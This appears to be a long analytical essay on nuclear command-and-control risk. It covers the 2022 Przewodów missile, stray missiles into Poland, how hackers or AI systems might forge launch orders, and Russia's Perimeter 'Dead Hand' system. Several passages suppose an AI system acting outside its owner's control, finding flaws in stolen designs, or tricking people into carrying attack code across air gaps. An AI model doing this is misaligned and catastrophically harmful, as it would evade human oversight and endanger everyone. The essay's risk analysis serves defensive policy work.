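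The National's source was wrong about where the missile landed. The source gave the landing point as 50.4501° north and 24.0311° east, which are exactly the figures the source quoted for central Kyiv's latitude and central Lviv's longitude. Four decimal places specify a position to within about ten metres, so a real impact would be very unlikely to match both numbers. Much more likely, somebody worked out where the mixed-up coordinates would lead and then treated the result as the place where the missile had landed. The source also described the point as seven kilometres east of Przewodów, although the men died in the village. The point is so close to the border that Harding's sources put it just inside Poland, while a commenter in the forum thread *I can't imagine a US intelligence official would be wrong on this* (2022) put it just outside.

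The eight-kilometre gap might not matter if the theory's supporters could say which two targets the planner had confused. Planners aim cruise missiles at particular buildings, such as power stations, rather than city centres. Kyiv is roughly 30 kilometres across and Lviv more than 10, so mixing the coordinates of a target in one with those of a target in the other could send a missile anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. The theory would therefore fit many impacts. It could fit this one if the Lviv target was on the city's western edge, but nobody has identified such a target.

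There were also many pairs of cities to choose from. Suppose Russia's targets that day were in ten cities, roughly the number of regions that reported strikes or air-defence fire. That gives 90 ways to combine one city's latitude with another's longitude. If a miss of eight kilometres counts as a match, each combination covers about 200 square kilometres. Without overlap, all 90 cover about 18,000, equal to 3 per cent of Ukraine's area. A random match would be unusual but not astonishing, and people looking for patterns could also have tried swapped or missing digits.

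The interceptor's launch area could explain where it landed. Cazalet thinks it probably came from around Lviv, where Ukraine had air defences. A line north from Lviv happens to reach the Polish border at about Kyiv's latitude. An interceptor that flew north from the Lviv area and came down just across the border would therefore land close to Lviv's longitude and Kyiv's latitude, without any mistake in its coordinates.

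### How an S-300 interceptor finds its target

Unlike a cruise missile, which follows a route that engineers have prepared, an interceptor has to chase a moving target. Cazalet explains that for the 5V55, a radar on the ground tracks the target and illuminates it with radio waves. The missile picks up the reflections and sends its measurements to the ground station, whose computer calculates a correction and transmits it to the missile. This repeats throughout the flight. The system steers the missile towards where the target will be, which may be in quite a different direction from where the target is now.

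Cazalet suggests that the Russian missile was flying west across the area that the Ukrainian battery was defending. To meet it, the interceptor would have had to aim further west, towards Poland. The land around Lviv has many hills above 400 metres, and one of them could have blocked the radar's view. Without corrections, the interceptor would have continued along its last course until it lost speed and fell. This is an informed reconstruction, and no public finding confirms that the radar lost its target.

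There are two explanations for why the missile didn't destroy itself in the air. Kumoch said its self-destruct system had failed. Cazalet writes that Soviet designers often left out a self-destruct timer because they wanted air-defence missiles to be able to hit ground targets too, and he counts the 5V55 among the missiles without one. In either case, the warhead was still dangerous when it reached the village.

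Coordinates could matter only in a ground attack, where the crew needs to know the location of a fixed target. Russia has used S-300 missiles this way in Ukraine, but its batteries were too far away to reach Poland, and the investigators placed the launch in Ukraine. In an interception, the operators select a moving target on radar and the system calculates the rest, so nobody enters the coordinates of a town.

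In July 2019, a missile that Syria had apparently fired at Israeli aircraft came down north of Nicosia, in Cyprus, more than 220 kilometres from its estimated launch site. Harding's article cited this as the closest parallel to Przewodów.

### Other missiles that crossed a border

India's accidental launch of a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan has a much clearer official explanation than most stray missile incidents. The missile took off on 9 March 2022 and landed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres from the border, without killing anyone. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force announced that a court of inquiry had found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and it dismissed three of them. It later told a Delhi court that the crew had known that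 the missiles' combat connectors were still plugged into a junction box. One of the dismissed officers challenged his dismissal, arguing that he had been trained only for maintenance. The launch was accidental in the strict sense, since nobody had decided to fire, and it happened even though trained people were present throughout.

In December 2022 a Russian Kh-55 missile fell in a forest near Bydgoszcz, in northern Poland, after crossing about 500 kilometres of the country. The Soviet Union had designed the Kh-55 to carry a nuclear warhead, but this one's warhead was inert. British military intelligence had judged a month earlier that Russia was probably firing such missiles as decoys. A passer-by found the wreck in April 2023. No public finding explains why the missile flew so far into Poland.

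The missile that fell near the village of Tarnawa-Kolonia on 30 July 2026 was a Kh-101, a newer Russian cruise missile, with a live warhead. It flew about 100 kilometres into Poland during an attack on Ukraine and left a crater 10 metres wide and 5 metres deep (Notes from Poland, 2026). Cezary Tomczyk, a deputy defence minister, at first said he could not rule anything out. The next day he called the incident a provocation and a test of the alliance, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Poland confirms Russian Kh-101 missile fell in Lublin region during mass attack*. But Polskie Radio reported that the authorities had not established whether the missile had malfunctioned, been damaged in flight or been sent into Poland deliberately.

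European Pravda's *Polish General Staff reveals how Russia spread disinformation after missile fell* (2026) describes how Russian media claimed within hours that the 2026 missile was Ukrainian. That claim was false, although Moscow had been right when it said the same about the 2022 missile. In both cases the wreckage was better evidence than either side's statements.

Three more Kh-101s fell in south-eastern Poland on 20 November 2026, about 35 kilometres from a military exercise by European troops. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that this was probably an intentional provocation, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged it deliberate, according to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks as Russian Kh-101 missile fall* (2026). President Donald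 Trump said that Russia hadn't meant to do it, and Tusk disagreed, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Сега's *В Полша са се взривили три руски ракети* (2026). Polish prosecutors are still considering whether Russia meant to send the missiles into Poland, along with technical failure, lack of fuel, navigation jamming and the effects of air defences, according to RMF24's *Koniec pracy śledczych w Mołodyczu. Teren pozostanie pod nadzorem służb*.

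A mistake in the flight plan is at least possible for the Russian missiles, because engineers programme their routes before launch. No published evidence shows that this happened in any of these cases. Missiles can land in the wrong country for many reasons, so such a landing is poor evidence of a typing error.

### If there had been a typing error

The argument that manual targeting prevents a machine from launching a missile has some merit. If a missile can't fly without a target, and a person has to supply it, then every launch needs that person's cooperation. The person might notice that something was wrong, ask a question or refuse. A typing error would be evidence for this view, because it would show that the person's role was more than a formality.

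But if a Russian planner did mix up Kyiv and Lviv, the mistake would show that somebody had entered part of a conventional cruise missile's route by hand. That was already fairly clear from Bellingcat's investigation, and we can learn little from it about nuclear missiles whose targets are stored months in advance.

The error would also suggest that the safeguard is weak. The missile would have launched toward a point in or beside a NATO country without the planner, the launch crew or any software stopping it. A person who misses a mistake in a number they typed themselves is unlikely to notice that an order is forged or that the warning behind it is false.

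Nor is typing a barrier to launch if the missile already holds a stored target, as American land-based missiles do.

The typing-error story, if true, would mostly be evidence of a danger, because it would mean that a single mistake had killed people in a NATO country during a war with a nuclear-armed state. That might be a reason to add more checks on the data, and perhaps to use software for some of them.

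### Hours to check the evidence

The response to the explosion is more relevant to nuclear risk. Poland convened its security committees and put some military units on higher alert. It also considered requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can do when it feels threatened. Meanwhile, officials examined the evidence. A NATO military official told CNN that an alliance aircraft over Poland had tracked the missile and that NATO and Poland had received the radar data. About 15 hours after the explosion, American officials were telling reporters that Ukraine had probably fired the missile. Stoltenberg said the same publicly within a day. The Polish prime minister then said that Article 4 might not be necessary.

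This delay mattered because much of the early information was wrong. An American intelligence official and the president of Ukraine, sources that leaders would normally take seriously, had both blamed Russia. If governments had needed to respond in the first few minutes, they might well have acted on a false report. Blair's timetable for a nuclear attack gives an American president seven minutes to deliberate.

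Officers had about that much time in the July 2026 incident. Polish radar detected the Kh-101 at 3:40 a.m., and the missile hit the ground less than six minutes later, before the pilot of an F-16 fighter could identify it. Інше ТВ's *Польські військові досі пояснюють, чому не збили російську ракету* (2026) reports that General Ireneusz Nowak, the operational commander, had the authority to order a shot. But Polish law required the pilot to intercept and identify the object first, unless it was attacking Poland. Ukrainian fighters were also chasing missiles near the border, and they didn't use NATO's electronic identification system, so radar alone couldn't rule out that the object was a Ukrainian fighter.

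The data had gaps too. The Polish defence publication Defense24 pointed out that a Kh-101 can't fly 100 kilometres in five and a half minutes at its usual speed, so the radar may have picked it up only after it had flown about 30 kilometres into Poland. Polish forces held their fire, and the missile exploded in a field. They could accept that risk because a single conventional missile wouldn't destroy their ability to respond later. A president facing a warning of a nuclear attack on the country's missile silos may not feel able to wait.

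## Could a computer intruder or an AI system send a launch order?

An intruder would find it very hard to launch a nuclear missile, but public evidence doesn't rule it out. In an interview published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an expert said we must assume a hacker could do it, although it is "very, very unlikely" and depends on who is trying and which system they attack. An AI system would face the same obstacles as a human hacker, whether directed by a government or acting on its own.

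### What an intruder would have to get past

An intruder could forge a launch order that crews would believe and obey, or could try to bypass the crews and command the missiles directly. *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times article by Blair reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, explains that the direct route is at least conceivable because a Minuteman missile fires when it receives the right short stream of computer code, whoever sent it.

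Both routes require random secret codes. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, so an AI system would be no more likely than a person to guess it on the first try. The intruder would have to steal the code or find a flaw that made it unnecessary.

Codes also protect missiles only if people use them properly. Blair (2015) says that until 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was eight zeroes, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that no such code was ever used to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair is right, then for years the code would not have stopped the crews it was meant to restrain.

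The crews of at least two launch centers, or several people on a submarine, would also have to accept a forged order as real, although they can check only the codes.

An attacker with years to prepare could instead tamper with a part or a program in the supply chain, before the military installs it. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), by a committee that advises the American secretary of defense, describes an example. From the late 1970s, Soviet intelligence recorded every keystroke on 16 electric typewriters in American diplomatic buildings in Moscow and Leningrad. The United States learned of it only through a tip from another country's intelligence service.

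### Air gaps, old computers and codes on paper

The usual reason for thinking that nuclear weapons are safe from hacking is the air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, write that American nuclear weapons are not networked and that nobody can hack them directly. They say the systems that transmit launch orders may be an exception.

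People can carry malicious software across an air gap. In 2008 a computer worm got into secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably because an authorised user plugged in an infected USB drive. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel allegedly built to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges, also reached isolated computers. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) uses both cases to argue that air gaps are not enough.

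Some generals have argued that the equipment's age protects it. In 2016 parts of the nuclear forces still relied on eight-inch floppy disks. Borja accepts that the disks make an attack harder, since they hold little data and computers don't run their contents automatically. But criminals were already spreading malicious software on floppy disks in 1989. Technicians may also have attached newer devices to an old system that wasn't designed to resist modern attacks.

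The code that identifies the president reportedly exists only in physical form, so nobody can steal it from a computer. This makes it harder to impersonate the president to the Pentagon. It protects less against someone who forges a message further down the chain of command, because the launch crews check a different set of codes.

Perhaps the best reason to think an intruder is unlikely to send a launch order is the amount of work it would take. Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that an attacker would need long reconnaissance, expert knowledge of one country's systems, rehearsals, and some idea of how the people there would react when things went wrong. Stuxnet took years of preparation and a great deal of intelligence work, and its target was a fuel plant, which should be easier to attack than an operational nuclear force. Lindsay thinks non-state groups are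 unlikely to have much ability to do this.

The Defense Science Board judged in 2013 that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, could create new weaknesses in well-protected systems. It found this somewhat reassuring because those countries have a lot to lose. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI system acting outside its owner's control, because the system would have no cities to protect.

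Borja reviewed the publicly known types of weakness in the American land-based missile force and found that, even combined, they did not give an attacker a plan for retargeting and launching a missile. She could use only unclassified sources. She adds that an attack would be much easier if someone inside the force helped, knowingly or not.

### What official reviews have found

The most direct evidence that somebody might forge a launch order comes from the mid-1990s. Blair learned from military officials that the Pentagon had found a weakness that could have let outside hackers take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine, which sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy was alarmed enough to change its procedures so that submarine crews would not accept an unexpected launch order without confirmation from a second source. Blair's account rests on interviews, but it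 fits the rule he described elsewhere that submarines would surface to check such an order.

In its broader findings, the Defense Science Board said that the Pentagon's red teams, which test its systems by attacking them, were "very successful" using tools that anyone could download from the internet. In exercises, they often caused so much disruption that organisers had to start again without the cyber attack. The board also found that counterfeit parts were widespread in military equipment. The Pentagon regularly tested whether its nuclear forces were reliable and ready, but had not tested most of their systems from end to end against a top-level cyber attack.

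In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that testers had taken control of new weapon systems with fairly simple tools and had mostly gone unnoticed. Poor password management was one cause. The GAO named no systems. Its staff later confirmed that the study covered nuclear ones, but this does not show that testers took over a nuclear weapon.

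The Pentagon's inspector general reported in the same year that three Air Force Space Command programmes had not followed some of the rules for protecting their supply chains. Borja notes that two of the three, the infrared warning satellites and a set of terminals that pass nuclear orders by satellite, belong to NC3. Warheads also have computer parts, and HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that the agency responsible for the warheads was still trying to list the systems that might have weaknesses.

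Congress now requires a yearly assessment of whether NC3 could withstand a cyber attack, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also ordered an independent "Failsafe Review", partly to prevent cyber risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General opened another audit, covering what the Pentagon has done about cyber risks in the most exposed NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026).

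### One loose card and 50 missiles

On 23 October 2010, five launch centers at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles. The outage lasted nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). Security cameras showed that the missiles were still in their silos. One analysis traced the fault to a loose circuit card in a computer at one launch center, which jammed a channel that all five centers shared.

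The Air Force said that the public had never been in danger and, according to the Associated Press (2010), that it had never lost the ability to launch. The second claim may well be true, because an airborne command post could have sent the orders, but it covers only authorized launches. Blair argued in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the launch centers had also lost the ability to detect and cancel an unauthorized one. Borja agrees that if somebody had forged a valid command and sent it by another route, the crews on the ground couldn't have stopped it, although the forger would still have needed the codes.

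After a similar fault in 1998, investigators recommended changes. The official report on the 2010 outage found that the Air Force had never made some of those changes, which might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on new hardware and software to stop it happening again.

### Why a shared fault matters more than another lock

The loose card defeated the squadron's backup arrangement because all five launch centers depended on the same channel.

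Suppose an intruder has to defeat three barriers: the codes, the isolation of the network and the judgement of the crews. If each barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion.

Now suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fault that defeats all three barriers at once. The total risk is about 0.00001 + 0.000000001 = 0.000010001, or about 10,000 times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared fault.

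| Barriers, each failing once in 1,000 attempts | Chance of a shared fault | Chance that everything fails |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Three | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Four | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

Adding a fourth barrier barely reduces the risk, while making the shared fault ten times rarer cuts it almost tenfold. A government that already has several good barriers should therefore look next for things they have in common, such as a part from one supplier that appears in several systems, or an insider with access to more than one of them.

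These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. In the model, failures also happen by chance, whereas a competent attacker would look for the shared fault on purpose. The effect of repeated attempts depends on the kind of fault. If the shared fault has a fresh 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing each time, 1,000 attempts raise the risk to about 1 in 100. If it is a permanent flaw, more attempts hardly change the odds, but an attacker who finds it can use it until somebody repairs it.

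### New equipment brings new connections

Cortino and Murphy write that modernised NC3 communications will rely more on internet-like networks and digital services, some of which may be unproven in wartime conditions. The Pentagon also wants to use more commercial systems and has discussed linking nuclear and conventional command networks. Each of these changes has practical advantages but also gives an intruder more possible entry points.

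The expert interviewed by the Nuclear Threat Initiative thought the most modern and complex systems were probably the most vulnerable, especially those controlling weapons on high alert. A later Defense Science Board report advised against making new nuclear weapon systems "networked by default", according to Federal News Network.

Commercial parts are cheaper and often work better, but the military knows less about how they were designed and built. Using them also makes shared faults more likely. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a weakness in the processors inside almost every modern computer and smartphone. Software patches didn't fully fix it, and manufacturers couldn't simply replace the chips because all those on sale had the same problem. If the codes, the communication links and the launch consoles all came to depend on similar processors, one such weakness could affect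 all three.

Known weaknesses may also last longer in missiles than in ordinary computers. An office can update its computers overnight, but Borja explains that the Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks or months ahead and needs approval from higher up, because a missile under repair can't cover its target.

Keeping the old equipment isn't safe either. Spare parts run out, and the Wyoming outage happened on an old system with no hacker involved. Engineers can best build in security while they are still designing the replacement, because later fixes cost more and sometimes don't work. The signs that this is happening are mixed so far. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) found that the Air Force had no risk management plan for the move from the Minuteman III to its successor, the Sentinel.

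### Blocking a launch is easier than causing one

Most of the known weaknesses could let an intruder delay a launch, for which breaking part of the system may be enough. Causing a launch is harder because the intruder has to get the codes, the form of the message, the route and the reaction of the crews all right. After the Wyoming outage, President Obama ordered a wider search for problems, and investigators found that hackers might have been able to shut down the guidance systems of Minuteman missiles through internet connections at the silos. Repairs would have taken days or weeks. In tests in 2015, new satellite terminals lost some nuclear emergency messages and garbled others, though a garbled order is much more likely to fail authentication than to launch a missile.

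Blocking every launch would still be hard because the United States can send orders by several routes to missiles, submarines and aircraft. Lindsay recommends this combination of spare links and different kinds of equipment as a defence. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace say that a cyber attack improved by AI might delay a country's retaliation long enough for the attacker to destroy its mobile launchers and submarines, even if it didn't disable the country's nuclear forces for good. They think such an attack would be an enormous gamble, because nobody can test it on the real target without risking an accidental nuclear war.

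An attack meant to block a launch could still cause one. Cortino and Murphy expect AI to threaten NC3 mainly by disrupting orders or sensor data, which would cause confusion and slow people down. They add that a state might see cyber attacks on parts of its NC3 as an attempt to disarm it, and might blame the wrong country. Lindsay describes a related problem in which a state finds an intruder in its nuclear network and can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. Leaders who fear they are about to lose control of their weapons have a reason to use them early, and codes and locks would not stop such a launch.

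Lindsay lists 21 ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear escalation. The list includes accidental and unauthorised launches, but most of the others involve leaders who misunderstand what is happening or decide that waiting is too dangerous. He considers all 21 very unlikely.

Governments might also respond to the threat by weakening their own safeguards. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country afraid of losing its leaders or its communications could give more people the authority to launch, or set up a system that fires automatically. Both would make retaliation more certain but leave fewer barriers for an intruder to defeat.

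### What better AI changes

AI systems can now find serious security flaws in widely used software and can do long programming tasks with little help. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI could improve computer security but is also a powerful tool for defeating it, and could create new threats to command and control.

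To attack an isolated system, an intruder has to find a flaw, get code onto the machine, make the code work as intended and avoid detection. AI helps most with finding flaws, and only if it can study the software. Anyone can examine a popular web program, but the software in a launch center is secret.

That secrecy has limits. The Defense Science Board reported "staggering losses" of design information from the Pentagon and its contractors, and an AI system could search stolen designs much faster than a team of people. An attacker could also buy the same commercial parts the military buys and have the AI system study them. Getting an attack across an air gap would still require a person, a disc or a tampered component. An AI system might trick somebody into carrying it across, but it could not rehearse the attack on the real network.

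AI could also increase the number of possible attackers. The board was confident in 2013 partly because very few states had the necessary experts. If AI can supply some of that expertise cheaply, more states could attempt the early stages of an attack. They would still need spies, access and years of information about the target, so AI's help probably matters less against nuclear systems than against ordinary ones.

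Defenders have a large advantage in being able to give an AI system the complete code and have it look for flaws before the equipment goes into service. But repairs are slow. If AI finds flaws in days and the Air Force takes months to fix them, the period of danger may grow even though the defenders know what is wrong.

All this assumes that the AI system starts outside the command network. An AI system that a government installs in the network is already past the air gap and may have permission to read or send messages there. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that this work is going ahead without the safety and security rules it needs, and calls for new fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed country. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also want governments to search their nuclear systems for weaknesses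 that AI could exploit.

### Forged voices and messages

An intruder might find it easier to deceive a person than a computer. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could help someone identify people with nuclear duties and send each of them a tailored message. A smartphone can exchange as many as 200 pieces of data with a mobile phone mast, and data brokers sell some of this information. An attacker could use it to work out who somebody is and their daily routine, then contact them through personal email, texts, calls or social media, where their employer might never see the messages.

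A copy of the president's voice wouldn't be enough to launch anything, because the Pentagon and the crews both check codes.

Other conversations in the chain may have less protection, such as a first warning to the president by mobile phone or a call between analysts about what they are seeing. A forged voice in one of these conversations couldn't authorise a launch, but it could lead to a mistaken one by persuading someone that an attack was real or that an adviser supported a strike.

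Shaw and colleagues also mention harassment and extortion, which could pressure an employee into helping an attacker. According to Borja, such an insider makes every other barrier easier to defeat. All of this evidence comes from interviews with 32 experts, so it shows that specialists find the danger plausible but not how likely it is.

In a defence law for 2025, Congress stated that the use of AI should not compromise how crews validate messages from their commanders. The Navy's rule from the 1990s is a practical example of how to protect that validation. A person who receives an unexpected order or warning can confirm it with a second source before acting, which helps against both forged voices and hijacked transmitters. The second source has to use a separate network and different people, or the same intruder could forge the confirmation too.

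## Has any state let a machine decide to launch?

There is no public evidence that any state has given a machine the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which went on combat duty in 1985 and still exists. In most detailed accounts, a few officers in a bunker make the final decision, but in the earliest account in English, they had almost nothing to decide.

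### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders and American planners both feared that a surprise attack would kill everyone who could order retaliation. Blair (2014) describes declassified studies which concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the leaders in Washington and destroy their means of sending orders. American presidents responded by allowing certain generals and admirals to order a launch under set conditions. Soviet leaders wouldn't share that authority with their officers, so they dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter.

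Someone at the top has to switch the system on, and by most accounts it is off in peacetime. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the General Staff switches it on by sending a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow, with part of the codes that normally stop lower ranks from firing. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, calls this step a "preliminary command", which the national leadership can issue once the warning system detects an attack.

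The fullest public description of what happens next comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped perfect the system and later spoke to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for Wired magazine:

1. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
2. If they find any, the system checks whether a link to the General Staff's war room still works.
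3. If a link works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without more signs of attack, the system shuts down, because leaders who could order a launch are probably still alive.
4. If every link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

A launch order from the bunker travels by command rocket, a missile that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Blair writes that the rockets are based in silos or on mobile launchers up to 600 miles away. They fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order directly to the nuclear missiles.

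American intelligence watched a test of this on 13 November 1984 but did not at first recognise it. A radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket took off and relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka. The two launches were 40 minutes apart.

The United States also once had command rockets, as a backup radio system, and they don't by themselves make a system automatic. The Soviet version was unusual, if Blair is right, because the missiles respond to the broadcast without any action by their local crews. Perimeter would therefore remove most of the people from the chain, even if a few officers in the bunker still had to agree.

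### What the officers in the bunker do

Blair's 1993 article gives the most alarming account. In it, the equipment detects explosions and a break in communications, writes the launch order, adds the codes and sends the order. A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is automatic. Some American intelligence analysts thought such a system unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Roanoke Times (1993).

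David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, gives the officers a much larger role. In an obituary of Yarynich for West Hawaii Today (2012), he calls Perimeter "partially automatic" and describes a handful of duty officers in buried concrete spheres who might have to decide whether to retaliate. Elsewhere he says there were three. Thompson describes a single man with a launch button, according to a summary by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

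These accounts are less independent than they look, because Yarynich was a main source for both Hoffman and Thompson and, according to Hoffman, also shared key details with Blair in the early 1990s. But Blair also interviewed other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed parts of what they told him. By 2007, Blair was calling the system "semi-automatic", in an article by Ron Rosenbaum for Slate.

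Former Soviet officials contradicted one another when an American defence contractor, BDM, interviewed them in the early 1990s. (The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes the project.)

| Official | What he told the interviewers |
|---|---|
| Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces | The system existed and, once activated in a crisis, would launch all missiles automatically |
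| Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms | It was working by the early 1980s, but people had to activate it and it was not completely automatic |
| Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff adviser on strategy | The military considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous |
| Viktor Surikov, a missile designer | Engineers designed an automatic system, but Marshal Akhromeyev rejected it on Korobushin's advice |

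Korobushin's statement is hard to reconcile with Surikov's, because Korobushin describes a working system that Surikov says he helped to stop. A plausible explanation is that there were two designs. Hoffman says that Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version, thought it was crazy, and then built one with officers in the bunker. That would fit what Katayev, Danilevich and Surikov said. Korobushin's statement and the 1993 version of Blair's account could both describe how the equipment behaves after activation without saying much about the officers' role. This seems the best reading of the evidence, but nobody outside Russia has seen the bunker's procedures.

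Even if the officers do decide, they may have little information. The sensors would indicate explosions, the phones would be dead, and the officers would know that the system exists for this situation. They could refuse to launch, but they couldn't call anyone to check the sensor readings.

RAND, an American research organisation, treats Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. For this to happen, leaders would have to switch the system on, the sensors would have to report an attack, every link to the General Staff would have to fail, and the officers would have to agree to launch. But one event could cause most of these. Rosenbaum asked what would happen if terrorists exploded a nuclear weapon in Russia. If it exploded in Moscow, the sensors would detect a real nuclear explosion and the links to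 the General Staff could fail, so both checks would indicate war. The main protection would then be that leaders had not switched the system on.

### Yarynich's case for the system

Yarynich thought Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. A leader who gets an uncertain warning and believes the country must fire within minutes or lose the chance has a strong reason to fire. With Perimeter, the same leader can switch the system on and wait. If the warning is false, nothing explodes and nobody launches. If it is true, the officers in the bunker can retaliate after the leader is dead. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military", Yarynich told Thompson, according to an extract that History News Network published as *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*.

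This is a serious argument because it addresses the short deadline that makes mistaken launches dangerous, but it depends on leaders using the system to buy time. Podvig writes that from the early 1970s onwards, the Soviet Union planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, which would support Yarynich's argument. Blair believed that the Soviet Union also adopted launch on warning. If Blair was right, Perimeter gave leaders a reason to wait but didn't stop them from planning to fire early.

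The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an attack. Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity". The secrecy makes more sense if the system's main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders.

### A bigger bunker in the Urals

Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that the system was working. In August 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump how dangerous the "legendary Dead Hand" could be, and Trump ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions (Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*).

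In September 2026 the news organisations The Sunday Times, Danwatch and the Dossier Center reported that Russia had greatly enlarged a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. They had reviewed about 2.5 million documents and public records. The Insider's summary, *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system*, lists about 20,000 tonnes of steel, at least 24 underground chambers, and more than 360 kilometres of cable in 2020 alone. A Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023. A retired general, V.G. Khalin, wrote in 2026 that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

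The reporters called this a revival of Dead Hand. Podvig disagrees, and told The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated". He accepts that Russia has carried out a large upgrade but sees no sign that it changed how the command system works. He thinks Perimeter is mainly a backup way of sending a launch order.

The purchasing records don't establish how automatic the system is, because it would need steel and cable either way. Khalin's phrase is more direct evidence, but a system with the "technical capability" for an automatic strike could still require officers to approve it. Digi24's *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* relays Danwatch's account of a "high degree of automation" that can bypass normal channels and reach the missiles directly, but Il Giornale's summary of the same investigation describes crews in the bunkers launching the command rockets. None of these reports describes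 machine learning in Perimeter, which follows fixed rules as far as outsiders can tell.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own "dead hand" because warning time was shrinking. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain the argument in *Delegating Destruction*, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so an attacker might destroy the command system before the president could act, or rush the president into a bad decision. If retaliation were automatic, an attacker would gain nothing from striking quickly.

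Lowther and McGiffin still appear to support the idea. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), published in the same magazine seven years later, describes them as believing that the United States needs such a system to deter an attack on Washington.

Short warning time is a real problem, since a president already has only minutes to deliberate, but it doesn't support both ways of automating a response equally. A system that waits for nuclear explosions, as Perimeter does, doesn't need much warning time, and a false radar track alone can't trigger it. It mainly protects against the death of the leaders. A system that fires before the warheads land would also save the missiles in their silos, but it would remove the minutes in which people could discover that the warning was false. The United States has less need for either system, because its submarines would probably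 survive a first strike. It does need to protect someone with the authority to give the submarines an order, and a working radio link to send it. More survivable links and clear rules about who takes over would help protect both without a machine that orders launches.

(The underwater drone in this argument is usually Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Schwartz and Horowitz list nuclear-armed underwater drones among Russia's new weapons but don't describe one that decides for itself whether to attack. A torpedo that steers itself after people have launched it is automated in a different sense from Perimeter.)

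### Do automated threats work better?

A state might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, compared the problem to two drivers racing towards each other, where the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can't swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage.

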